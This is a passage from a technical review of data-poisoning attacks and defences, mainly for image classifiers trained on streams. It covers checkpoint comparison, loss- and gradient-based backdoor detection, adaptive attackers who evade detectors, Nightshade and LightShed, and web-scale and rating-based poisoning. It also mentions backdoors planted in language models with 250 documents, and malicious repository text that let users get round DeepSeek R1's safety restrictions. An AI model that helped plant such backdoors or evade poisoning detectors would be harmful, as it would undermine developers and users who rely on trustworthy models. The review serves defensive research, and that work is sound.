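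The method's clearest advantage is over adversarial training, which was about 5 to 7 points less accurate on clean data. Accuracy on clean data matters because a defender does not know when an attack will start and has to keep the defence running all the time. Clipping was even more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its small updates, which keep the model close to its state after the burn-in phase.

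The test is limited because the stream contained nothing the model needed to learn. A CIFAR-10 model that stopped training would have kept its 86.3%, more than any defended model in the table. The results therefore show how well each defence limits harm, but not how much it would slow a model that has to adapt to new kinds of pictures.

It is also unclear how much of the lead over adversarial training comes from the old checkpoint. Friendly adversarial training, a variant that uses milder changes, reached 76.2% on the attacked CIFAR-10 stream without any checkpoint. That is about halfway between plain adversarial training (75.3%) and the method that uses the checkpoint (77.3%). Three other variants scored 68.4% to 72.5%, below plain adversarial training.

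Sample correction takes much more computation than clipping. On CIFAR-10, training on one batch of 100 images took 0.021 seconds with no defence, 0.025 with clipping, 0.324 with sample correction and 0.374 with adversarial training. On SVHN, sample correction took only 0.069 seconds, presumably because few images exceeded the threshold for correction. Zhu and colleagues consider the extra storage acceptable because developers commonly save checkpoints anyway. A fifteenfold increase in training time may be a greater obstacle than storage for a service that skips careful inspection to save computation.

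### Was the attack hidden?

The undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% before the trigger batch arrived, and then to 50.4%. Monitoring accuracy could have revealed the first drop. In Pang and colleagues' experiments with altered images, accuracy before the trigger batch mostly stayed near 80% or 81%.

The preparation was also very short. The attacker released the trigger batch once the training loss had risen past a monitoring threshold. This took one batch on the undefended model, while the defended models took three batches on CIFAR-10, four or five on CIFAR-100 and seven to nine on SVHN. These runs are closer to a fast, strong attack than to a slow build-up over hundreds of updates. A monitor that halted training at its own threshold could have prevented the final drop.

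The trigger batch itself caused a 25.3-point drop in the undefended model, about twice the largest single-step drop that Pang and colleagues measured with altered images. Zhu and colleagues give budgets of 0.064 and 0.1 for their illustrations, so the images may have been altered by 16 to 26 brightness steps. The 25.3-point drop is therefore not a reliable estimate of what an attacker could do at 8/255.

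A preliminary experiment with federated learning ran longer. In that setting the defender sees gradients and cannot correct images, so Zhu and colleagues used the discrepancy with an old checkpoint to decide when to clip. After 500 accumulative updates and before any trigger, accuracy was 69.2% without a defence, 79.0% with ordinary clipping and 79.8% with selective clipping, so consulting the checkpoint added less than one point. On clean data, both kinds of clipping ended at 85.4%.

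### An attacker who knows about the comparison

Zhu and colleagues considered an adaptive attacker who has the defender's checkpoint, knows about Memorization Discrepancy and tries to avoid being detected by it. This attacker adds the gradient of the discrepancy, weighted by β, to the usual target direction, which combines accuracy with fragility. The table shows the result on CIFAR-10.

| Weight β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
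|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the trigger batch | 81.4% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy after it | 51.3% | 59.9% | 69.8% | 74.9% |
| Drop in points | 30.0 | 21.0 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

Avoiding the measure weakened the attack considerably. Zhu and colleagues conclude that poisoning differs from fooling a finished model, where attackers can often meet an extra condition without losing much effectiveness. This is plausible, since an accumulative attacker needs to change the current model in a particular way and so has less freedom to meet other conditions.

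All four columns come from training without a defence, so they show what the attacker gives up but not whether the images then get past sample correction. Against the ordinary attack, a model with sample correction kept 77.3% accuracy. If an adaptive attacker's images went uncorrected, accuracy would be lower, at about 69.8% with β = 0.1 and 74.9% with β = 0.2, the latter being about what clipping achieves. The missing experiment is to run the adaptive attack against the defended model and report how many images exceed the threshold.

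A more direct attack also seems possible. In the current formula, the attacker chooses images that will reduce the *next* model's discrepancy after training on them, but the defender measures each image's discrepancy when the image arrives. An attacker could instead include this measurement in the pixel search and keep every image just below the threshold. This would leave the attacker more freedom than minimizing the discrepancy.

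Attackers who cannot read the current model have to fit their images to another version. Zhu and colleagues computed the attack on earlier models and applied it to a current model defended by sample correction. Accuracy afterwards was 78.2% when the attack used the model from epoch 30, 78.9% for epoch 20 and 79.7% for epoch 10, compared with 77.3% when the attacker read the current parameters. The defence held up, but an attack computed on the wrong model is weaker to begin with, and without an undefended run for comparison, these results cannot show how much of the accuracy was due to the defence.

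Testing adaptive attacks one at a time cannot rule out a better one. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) instead seeks certificates, which are proofs that no poisoning strategy can do more than a stated amount of damage, even if the attacker adapts while watching the model learn. Zhu and colleagues offer no such guarantee.

### Limits and later work

Zhu and colleagues name two main limits. Setting the threshold takes careful preparatory analysis, which adds to a developer's work. The method also does not yet work when a model is trained from scratch on a fixed, poisoned dataset. In that case, every checkpoint has learned from the poison, and the attacker has not fitted the images to any one version of the model. Accuracy still fell under every defence they tried.

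No independent group appears to have retested Memorization Discrepancy since 2023. The most similar later method, from *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, compares the model before and after each task and judges the task as a whole. The defender saves the parameters, trains on the new task and measures how much the average activity of the network's layers has changed. An early task, assumed to be clean, shows how steeply these changes normally add up from layer to layer. If a later task produces a steeper rise, the defender restores the saved parameters and skips that task.

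That study used ordinary image corruptions such as blur as poisons, with no small perturbation budget, so it does not test whether the comparison works on faint changes. Restoring a checkpoint would also be harder after accumulative poisoning, because the version saved just before the trigger batch has normal accuracy but is still fragile. The defender would have to go back to a version from before the accumulative phase, and may not know when that phase began.

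Research on world models, which predict the results of actions, also supports the need for a trustworthy earlier version. In *When the World Lies* (2026), three of four poisoned world models fell within the normal variation among seven clean ones on several standard checks. The poisoned models' predictions drifted slightly more over several steps, but this drift could not be used for detection without a matching clean model. A checkpoint from the same training run can serve as that match if it predates the attack.

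A clean reference is not enough to detect poisoning reliably when the attacker plans for it. Hu and colleagues studied a defender who uses a reference world model to predict each recorded outcome and flags records that deviate from the prediction. When they made the attacker penalise such deviations more heavily, the poisoned records came to resemble clean ones and were harder to filter out.

Developers who download a model may have no clean version. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) proposes recording the released model's safe behaviour as the reference for further training. The training program previews each update and penalises only those expected to weaken the recorded behaviour. A similar preview on a data stream could compute the update for an incoming batch, measure accuracy on trusted images and discard the update if accuracy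 collapsed. This would stop a trigger batch before it did harm, but it would require an extra test for every update and leave the prepared model as fragile as before.

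## Loss curves, learning speed and gradients as warning signs

A checkpoint comparison uses two versions of the model, but a training program that passes over a fixed set of images many times can record each image's loss and gradient in every epoch. Several defences search these records for images that the model learns unusually early or whose gradients are unlike any others in their class.

### Early learning of backdoors

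A typical backdoor attack puts one pattern on thousands of images that all carry the same label. Because the pattern stays the same while the pictures vary, its effect on the weights builds up, like that of the repeated faint pattern in the linear classifier. The model links the pattern to the label before it has learned much about the pictures, so the loss on the backdoored images falls early.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured the loss under nine attacks that each poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on backdoored images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss tended to fall faster for attacks that succeeded more often.

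Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs does not work. Backdoored images have a lower loss on average, but some still have a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 backdoored images left. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too.

Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap before they use it. For the first 20 epochs, the training program minimises

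sign(*L* − γ) × *L*

for each image, where *L* is the image's loss and γ is 0.5. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the correct label a probability of 61%, so clean images tend to hover around that level. The loss on backdoored images falls so fast that many of them drop well below it anyway.

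The program then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. For the remaining 80 epochs, it raises the loss on those 500 and lowers it on all the others. The 500 can include at most a tenth of the 5,000 backdoored images, but that can be enough, because unlearning the pattern on some images weakens it on all of them.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this method reduced the average success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. On unpoisoned data, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. It did worse against Blend, which lays a faint second picture over the whole image. Blend still succeeded 16.23% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that such overlays are harder to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar patterns. When the attacker poisoned 70% of the training set, two of the four attacks tested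 still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The defence failed more seriously in later comparisons. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that an attack that adds a faint wave pattern succeeded 97.61% of the time despite the defence, compared with 0.09% in the original CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Splitting the data repeatedly

Splitting the images by loss only once leaves many clean images among the suspected ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) repeats the split so that each round makes the next one easier. Its method, HARVEY, trains a model to learn the backdoor and little else.

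An ordinary model trains for 20 epochs, and the half of the data with the lowest loss becomes the suspicious set. A new model then trains on that set and unlearns the other half. Backdoored images now make up a larger share of what the model learns, so the gap between their loss and that of clean images widens. After 20 such rounds, the program flags the images whose given label the model assigns a probability above one half. It then uses the model from the first round, which still recognises some clean images, to remove clean images from the flagged set. The final model trains on all the images that are not flagged.

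The table shows how often four attacks succeeded against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. BadNets adds a small square, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The clean-label attack keeps the labels correct and alters half the images of one class by up to 16/255. The other three attacks poison 10% of the training set and change labels. The table also includes DBD, an older defence that relies on the opposite warning sign. DBD first learns features without labels, then treats the half of the data with the *highest* loss as suspect, because a wrong label does not fit the image.

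| Attack | No defence | *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | DBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| Blend | 100% | 6.6% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Clean-label | 100% | 0.8% | 100% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 55.8% | 15.3% | 1.2% |

HARVEY kept accuracy within 0.8 points of the undefended model, while Li and colleagues' method lost almost 15 points against the clean-label attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the Blend attack succeeded 99.99% of the time against Li and colleagues' method, even with the best of the six values of γ that Zhao and Wressnegger tried.

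DBD treats difficulty as a sign of poison, but difficult clean images also fit their labels badly, and about 88% of the images it flagged on CIFAR-10 were clean. Against the clean-label attack, the half it marked as suspicious contained 50.46% of the poisoned images, about what a random half would contain. This makes sense, since there were no wrong labels to find.

HARVEY makes the opposite mistake and flags clean images that are easy to learn, especially those in the class the attacker chose. Against the BadNets attack, it flagged about 9,000 images, 4,000 of them clean. CIFAR-10 has enough images to train on without those 4,000, but a rare class might not have enough left.

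### Attackers who interfere with the signal

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an attacker who fills part of the training set with copies of one clean image. The copies are very easy to learn, so the method may target them instead of the backdoor. The method still kept the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.57%, but accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced useful images. This attacker did not try to make the poison itself slower to learn.

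Li and colleagues argue that slowing the fall in loss would defeat the attacker's purpose, because a pattern that is hard to learn makes a weak backdoor or requires more poisoned images. Two of the attacks in their loss measurements did slow the fall somewhat, but their defence still stopped both.

However, an attacker can weaken an early-learning signal without giving up the backdoor, at least when they know which part of the network the defender is watching. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* gives the network an extra branch meant to absorb whatever the model learns early. An adaptive attacker optimised the poison so that this branch would learn it poorly. The backdoor then succeeded 55.59% of the time in the extra branch and 99.84% of the time in the main one.

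*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests another problem for methods that train on a concentrated set of suspect examples. In one experiment, small language models trained on poisoned number sequences answered in German more often when a prompt contained the name Michael. But 5,000 or 9,000 poisoned examples had this effect only when the training data also included clean examples. If some image backdoors behaved the same way, a model trained mostly on suspect examples might fail to learn the backdoor it is supposed to detect. This is speculative, and HARVEY's results show no sign of it for the attacks it was tested on.

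### Learning speed when the whole set is poisoned

For availability attacks on whole training sets, learning speed is more useful for predicting damage than for choosing images to remove. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, 22 of them within a perturbation budget of 8/255. They recorded the epoch when training loss first fell below 0.5 and the highest test accuracy over 100 epochs. Models whose loss fell below 0.5 sooner tended to have lower peak test accuracy.

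They used the highest accuracy because a developer with some clean validation images can keep the best model from the run instead of the last one. This makes a large difference to some attacks.

| Perturbation | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues' noise, 250 search steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| The same method, 100 search steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| Huang and colleagues' noise, separate for each image | 33.77% | 32.83% |
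| Four plain coloured squares, one set per class | 24.51% | 11.45% |

The noise that led to the lowest final accuracy was among the less harmful by this measure. A developer who stopped training at epoch 8 would have had a model about seven times as accurate as the final one. This is probably because the model still learns from the pictures until it has picked up the noise, so noise that it learns slowly leaves more time for useful learning. The coloured squares needed no optimisation, and a network can learn them almost at once.

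An attacker who expects early stopping therefore has to choose noise that the model learns quickly, which makes the training loss fall unusually early. A developer could look for that fall, but every image in the set carries the noise, so the run has no clean images that the model learns more slowly to compare against. The developer would need to know how quickly the same network learns a clean set of similar difficulty. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the damage but did not test whether learning speed could be used to detect the poisoning.

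### Isolated gradients

A targeted poison can work without an easily learned pattern. In gradient matching, the altered images together imitate the gradient that the target image would produce with the wrong label. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that few of the altered images contribute much to this imitation. In attacks with 500 altered CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest group that still made the attack succeed. When the network started from random parameters, about 8% of the altered images, or 40, were enough. When training changed only the last layer, whose gradient is much easier to match, about 90% were needed.

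During training, the gradients of these effective images move away from those of their class and towards the target's. The gradients still differ from one another because each image starts from a different picture. Likewise, in the earlier gradient-matching example, the sum of 500 gradients was close to the useful direction, although the cosine between any two of them was only about 0.01.

Yang and colleagues use this isolation to remove the images. After a warm-up of 10 epochs, the mildest version of their method, EPIC, picks a tenth of the images in each class as representatives, so that every image has a representative with a similar gradient. A representative that represents only itself is isolated, and EPIC drops it from training. It repeats the search every few epochs. To save time, it compares gradients with respect to the input of the last layer, which account for most of the variation.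 The method needs no clean reference data.

Filters based on loss did not work against this attack. When Yang and colleagues dropped the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they lost more clean images and still missed many of the effective poisons.

Two later papers, both proposing rival defences, tested EPIC again. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) adapted a pretrained network using only 50 images per class, with 14% of the images poisoned, and counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope, one of the attacks in the table, surrounds the target with altered images in a network's feature space. Narcissus and Sleeper Agent are backdoor attacks.

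| Test of EPIC | Attack | Success without → with | Accuracy without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 8/255 | Gradient matching | 45% → 2.3% | 94.95% → 92.50% |
| Yang and colleagues, 16/255 | Gradient matching | 90% → 10% | 92.01% → 91.15% |
| Yang and colleagues, 16/255 | Sleeper Agent | 78.54% → 11.55% | 94.42% → 88.28% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | Gradient matching | 100% → 0% | 89.45% → 70.66% |
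| Branch and colleagues | Gradient matching | 44% → 10% | 94.84% → 85.14% |
| Branch and colleagues | Narcissus | 43.95% → 27.31% | 94.89% → 82.20% |
| Branch and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope | 46% → 42% | 89.84% → 81.95% |

In all three papers EPIC greatly weakened gradient matching, but it also lowered accuracy, by between about 1 and 19 points. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to the size of the training set. Yang and colleagues used all of CIFAR-10 even when they adapted a pretrained network. With 50 images per class, each gradient has few neighbours and each removal reduces accuracy more. At EPIC's strongest setting, accuracy fell to between 16% and 33%.

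The Bullseye Polytope results are harder to reconcile. EPIC barely affected the attack in Branch and colleagues' test, but reduced its success from 80% to 0% when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a network. Developers of a rival method may not have tuned EPIC as carefully as its own developers did.

The finding about effective poisons may also explain why EPIC stopped most attacks in Han and colleagues' comparison of detectors but missed most of the altered images. If an attack depends mainly on a small fraction of the altered images, a defence can stop it without finding the rest. However, unusual and difficult photographs can also have isolated gradients, so EPIC probably discards some of the examples most useful for training.

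To avoid EPIC, an attacker would have to produce altered images whose gradients form clusters. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and to weaken the attack. They did not test this, but they suggest investigating a better choice of starting images.

Noticing an unusual gradient is also not enough to block its effect. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) tested training that clips gradients and adds noise to them. This defence did little against one strong availability attack, even though the differences between gradients were still visible.

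### Why each attack leaves a different trace

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence relies on some assumption about the attack, stated or not. Early-loss methods assume that many images share a shortcut. EPIC assumes that the harmful images are few and have no close neighbours, which would be false for thousands of images with the same pattern and label.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracked six backdoor attacks using mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity, such as a network's internal features, gives about another. The backdoored data behaved differently from clean classes only in certain phases of training, and its behaviour varied between attacks. A detection threshold tuned on one attack may therefore miss another.

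Accumulative poisoning fits neither assumption well, because the gradients of the altered batches partly resemble the clean gradient. In the two-parameter example, with λ = 0.02, the attacker's target direction is only 12 degrees from the clean gradient. The gradients of individual clean images in a real batch probably differ from one another by much more. The attacker's objective also gives no reason to expect the altered images to have an especially low or high loss. In most of their runs, Pang and colleagues altered every image, so there was no clean majority from which an altered image could stand out.

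This is an inference from the objectives. The experiments with early-loss methods and EPIC described here used backdoors and targeted attacks, and a deep network might reveal accumulative samples in some way that we wouldn't expect from the objective.

### When each image arrives only once

All the experiments above made repeated passes over a fixed set of data. Li and colleagues' method needs 20 epochs before it isolates anything, and HARVEY needs more than 200 before its final training begins. An image used only once in training has a single loss value, so it has no loss curve. The ideas below about how a service might recover some of that history are therefore untested.

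One way to get a loss curve for a new image is to run it through ten saved checkpoints of the model and record the loss at each. None of those checkpoints was trained on the image, so the curve shows when the model learned to recognise similar images. If an attacker has been submitting the same backdoor pattern for weeks, the loss on new images with that pattern should have fallen unusually quickly between checkpoints. The first images with the pattern would not show this rapid drop. Memorization Discrepancy compares the model's outputs at two points on this kind of curve.

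A contributor's earlier samples could serve the same purpose. Early learning comes from a pattern that many images share, so the loss on one contributor's successive submissions might fall relative to the loss on other people's images of the same class. Like momentum in distributed training, this method requires stable identities, and an attacker with many accounts could spread the pattern among them.

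A replay store, which keeps recent images so that the model can train on them again, would bring back real loss curves. But early-loss methods let a model learn the poison before they remove it, and a trigger batch does its damage in one update. The service would therefore have to train a separate copy on the stored images and keep those images from the live model until the check was complete. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY took 0.95 hours in total, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training, and a service would have a similar overhead for every new store of images.

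Gradient isolation seems easier to transfer, because one pass through the current model gives an image's gradient. But judging whether an image is isolated requires enough others to compare it with. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten per class. At its mildest setting, EPIC would choose one representative for those ten, assign all of them to it and drop none. The service would have to store images for comparison and recompute their gradients as the model changed. De Gaspari and colleagues' results suggest that 50 per class would be too few. The signal might also appear too late, since Yang and colleagues saw the effective poisons become isolated only after the network had trained for several epochs on data that included them.

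It may also be possible to detect the joint effect of poisoned samples without any training history. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a small poisoned set must influence training collectively, so its samples may be related in ways that show in the data themselves, such as the same phrase attached to very different pictures. They use fixed pretrained networks to rank image–text pairs by six measures of these relationships, then remove pairs that rank near the top on several of them. In 19 attack settings, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

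A service could apply this kind of filter to a window of recent data before training on it. But the filter would have much less to compare in a stream of images with only class labels, because all six measures use the accompanying text. TraceGuard also missed poison in some tests with adaptive attackers and removed clean examples from collections that contained no poison.

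## Evidence from systems in use

None of the studies cited here reports a confirmed case of accumulative poisoning with small pixel changes outside an experiment. People have poisoned systems in use by other means. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. The training data for the language model DeepSeek R1 included that text, which gave users a way around the model's safety restrictions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) lists demonstrations against live products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, but those used documents the product looked up while answering, not training data.

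Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for this attack by searching two datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different images. In CC3M, which has about 3 million images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M.

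The CC3M search would have caught even tiny changes, because the researchers had the original files and could check for exact matches. For LAION-400M, they had only the features a neural network had computed for each original image, and they ignored images whose features had barely changed, so a faint perturbation could have gone undetected. They also counted 175 million modified images across 4.1 million domains in one later download, but inspected only a few thousand of those domains.

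The lack of reported attacks on data streams is even weaker evidence that they are rare. If accuracy collapsed after one update, a company might blame a software fault, restore an older model and never examine the images. It would also have little reason to publish what happened. But the attack needs access that few outsiders have, so it may be rare after all.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists probably make the most real-world use of small changes to training images. Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago, alter a picture before the artist posts it online. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from imitating the artist's style by making the picture's style look different to a model. Nightshade is meant to damage models trained on pictures without permission.

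Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, describe how it does this. The program takes a picture *x* of, say, a car, and an image *a* of something else, such as a cow. It then looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖F(*x* + δ) − F(*a*)‖,

where F gives the features that an image generator works with. The picture still looks like a car to people and still has a caption about a car, but a generator that trains on it learns to connect the word with features of cows. Fowl and colleagues' perturbations had a similar effect on classifiers. Nightshade has no limit per pixel. It limits the change to 0.07 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network.

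The effect depends on many altered pictures, and according to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, it is strongest when every picture of a subject gets the same change, for example when all pictures of cars are altered so that models learn them as cows. If some users turned cars into cows in this way and others turned them into hats, the changes would partly cancel out.

In Shan and colleagues' own training runs, about 100 pictures altered with Nightshade were enough to corrupt what a model drew for one subject. Such a model trains on billions of images, but only thousands of them may show a given subject. The runs provide no evidence that Nightshade has harmed any company's model, and little evidence about the classifiers used in most poisoning experiments. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, says in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that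 Nightshade doesn't interfere with classifiers at all.

Protecting a picture takes time and can visibly change it. According to the user guide, a stronger setting generally makes the changes more visible. An artist who uses both programs told Scientific American that the changes are sometimes noticeable, which she called a "necessary sacrifice", and that treating one picture can take hours. The programs also can't protect pictures that a company has already collected.

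Many people have accepted these drawbacks, or at least tried the programs. Glaze reached five million downloads in 21 months, according to Zhao. The project website for LightShed, a method for defeating both programs, gives a total of over 8.8 million downloads for Glaze and Nightshade combined. These figures don't measure how many altered pictures are online or how many have ended up in training sets.

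### What a public tool gives away

Shan and colleagues tried several ways to detect Nightshade's pictures, with weak results. Two years later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, detected 99.98% of them with no false alarms on the clean images in their test. To do this, they ran the public programs on ordinary pictures, which gave them as many pairs of clean and altered images as they wanted.

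*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the method. A network trained on such pairs takes in an image and outputs an estimate of the perturbation, δ̂. For a clean image the estimate should be almost blank. The program measures the estimate's entropy, which is zero for a blank map and rises as the map becomes more varied. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the image and subtracts the estimate:

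*x*_clean = *x* − δ̂.

LightShed misses one altered picture in 5,000, so artists would have to post about 500,000 altered pictures of the same subject to get 100 past it.

If the company deletes every flagged picture, artists who only want to keep their work out of training sets get what they want. The subtraction step threatens them because it makes the pictures usable again.

Static detectors did much worse in the experiments described earlier, probably mainly because they had few poisoned examples to learn from. SAGE had two verified poisoned images, and a defender on a data stream usually has none. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the perturbation looks different in each image, "but it's still the same process that is applied". When a program is distributed to millions of users, the people it is meant to work against also get access to that process.

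A private attacker has this problem to a lesser degree. The perturbations in an accumulative attack depend on the current model, the trigger batch and the attacker's settings, and the defender knows only the model. But the method is public, so a defender could run it against the model with many trigger batches of their own and train a detector on the results. Nobody appears to have tried this. LightShed provides some evidence that it could work, since one trained network recognised perturbations from several programs.

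Removing a perturbation may not require examples. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models also defeat protective perturbations.

### What access outsiders have

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an outsider could spend no more than $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the large public datasets they priced. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Over six months, the researchers logged more than 800 downloads of these datasets that they could have poisoned.

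Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but training sets use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, taken on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes, and edit the article just before. They estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way. They consider an attack on that scale unlikely, because Wikipedia would block the accounts.

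Six of the datasets have since closed some of these openings by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. The most popular download program can check these hashes, but three datasets released after the warning had none. Checking also rejects images with harmless changes. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online in 2023 matched the originals, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A hash can detect only changes made after it was recorded, so a picture that an artist or attacker altered earlier will still match.

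Carlini and colleagues suggested delaying each Wikipedia snapshot to give moderators time to revert bad edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share reverted in time from 50% to 90%. They add that the delay may fail against an attacker who makes imperceptible changes over time that affect only machines, which closely resembles accumulative poisoning.

Attackers could also poison a model through user feedback, though the two examples here are hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could coax a chatbot into bad answers and then give them "thumbs up" ratings. If the developer trains on those ratings, the model's behaviour could shift gradually without anyone breaking into the company. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel assistant that learns which airline sellers its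 users prefer. Automated accounts give it five stars when it picks a fraudulent seller and one star when it picks an honest one.

Ratings come closest to the stream experiments because they arrive over time and update a model in use. But the person giving them can't read the model's parameters and doesn't know which ratings the developer will use, or when. The table compares the access each of these people has.

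| Who | What they can change | Reads the current parameters? | Controls when training uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in Pang and colleagues' image experiments | Every image in up to 1,000 successive batches, slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer of expired domains | All images at those addresses, without limit | No | No |
| Wikipedia editor | Article text, until someone reverts it | No | No, but can predict the snapshot |
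| Nightshade user | Their own pictures, slightly | No | No |
| User who rates answers | Their own prompts and ratings | No | No |

In one test, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on batches of 3,072 images. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of a shuffled dataset would have about one image in every three such batches, while Pang and colleagues' attacker usually altered all 100 images in each batch. An outsider with so little control over each batch could not steer the model step by step.

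An outsider who poisons a dataset may not need to keep the changes small, because nobody looks at most of the images in a dataset as large as LAION-400M. In the same test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025%, and made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. They kept the captions the same but did not limit how much the images could change. Artists have more reason to keep changes small, because people are supposed to enjoy their pictures.

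### What counts as small in text

Text has no pixel values, and changing even one word is visible, so "small" means different things in different papers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers call an attack stealthy if the poison is hard to detect, but also if the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. The review recommends treating these as separate properties, because an attack can have one without the other.

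In the best-known experiment, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents did not have to resemble normal ones, so the result is closer to Carlini and colleagues' 1,000 replaced images than to faint noise on every image. A filter that caught 99.9% of such documents would raise the number needed from 250 to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that this would still be only 0.0003% of the training text for a very large model.

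A closer match to the perturbation budget would be a limit on how much each text may differ from its original, for example in meaning or in the number of words changed. An attacker who submits ratings can't make each one subtler and can only spread them over more accounts and more time. Defences that track contributors then have the limits already described for attackers who change identity.

### Records of data and updates

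Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each of two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, which both came with hashes. Only one program per dataset could verify them. The sample is small, but it gives some indication of what developers check. Broader figures on what companies monitor would be more useful, but the recent work on monitoring mostly consists of proposals.

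Zhang and colleagues' position paper proposes logging every rating along with the account's standing and how fast it submits, then looking for bursts, regular timing or sudden shifts in the scores, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from a single region. This would expose a careless botnet, but a patient attacker could stay below any such threshold. For model updates, the paper proposes recording who submitted each one and flagging updates that change the parameters by an unusually large amount. This might catch a trigger batch but would probably miss the accumulative phase, whose updates can all be of ordinary size.

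Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep more records, including the source and date of each training example and any changes made to it. They also discuss saving the state of training at every step, including the parameters before and after, the gradients, the random seeds and the batch, but expect storage to be a major obstacle.

The storage needed to save a model's parameters after every update depends on the model's size. A copy of a ResNet-18's parameters takes up about 44 megabytes at the usual precision, so saving one after each of 1,000 updates would need 44 gigabytes, which is practical. For a model with a trillion parameters at half that precision, the same record would need 2,000 terabytes.

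A developer can use less storage by saving one checkpoint, the random seeds and the batches, and repeating the training if something goes wrong. The 100,000 CIFAR-10 images in an accumulative phase of 1,000 updates take up only about 0.3 gigabytes uncompressed. But Banerjee and Aarne note that training often doesn't give exactly the same result twice, and they call for research on making it repeatable.

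Such a record could also help a defender decide which checkpoint to restore. After a collapse, the defender could apply the same trigger batch to each saved or rebuilt version of the model and find the earliest version that it visibly harms. This search should work at least roughly, because in Pang and colleagues' gradient experiments a trigger batch did more damage the longer the preparation had lasted. The defender would probably have to restore a somewhat older version than the one found, because the earliest altered batches may have begun preparing the model before the trigger batch could do visible harm.
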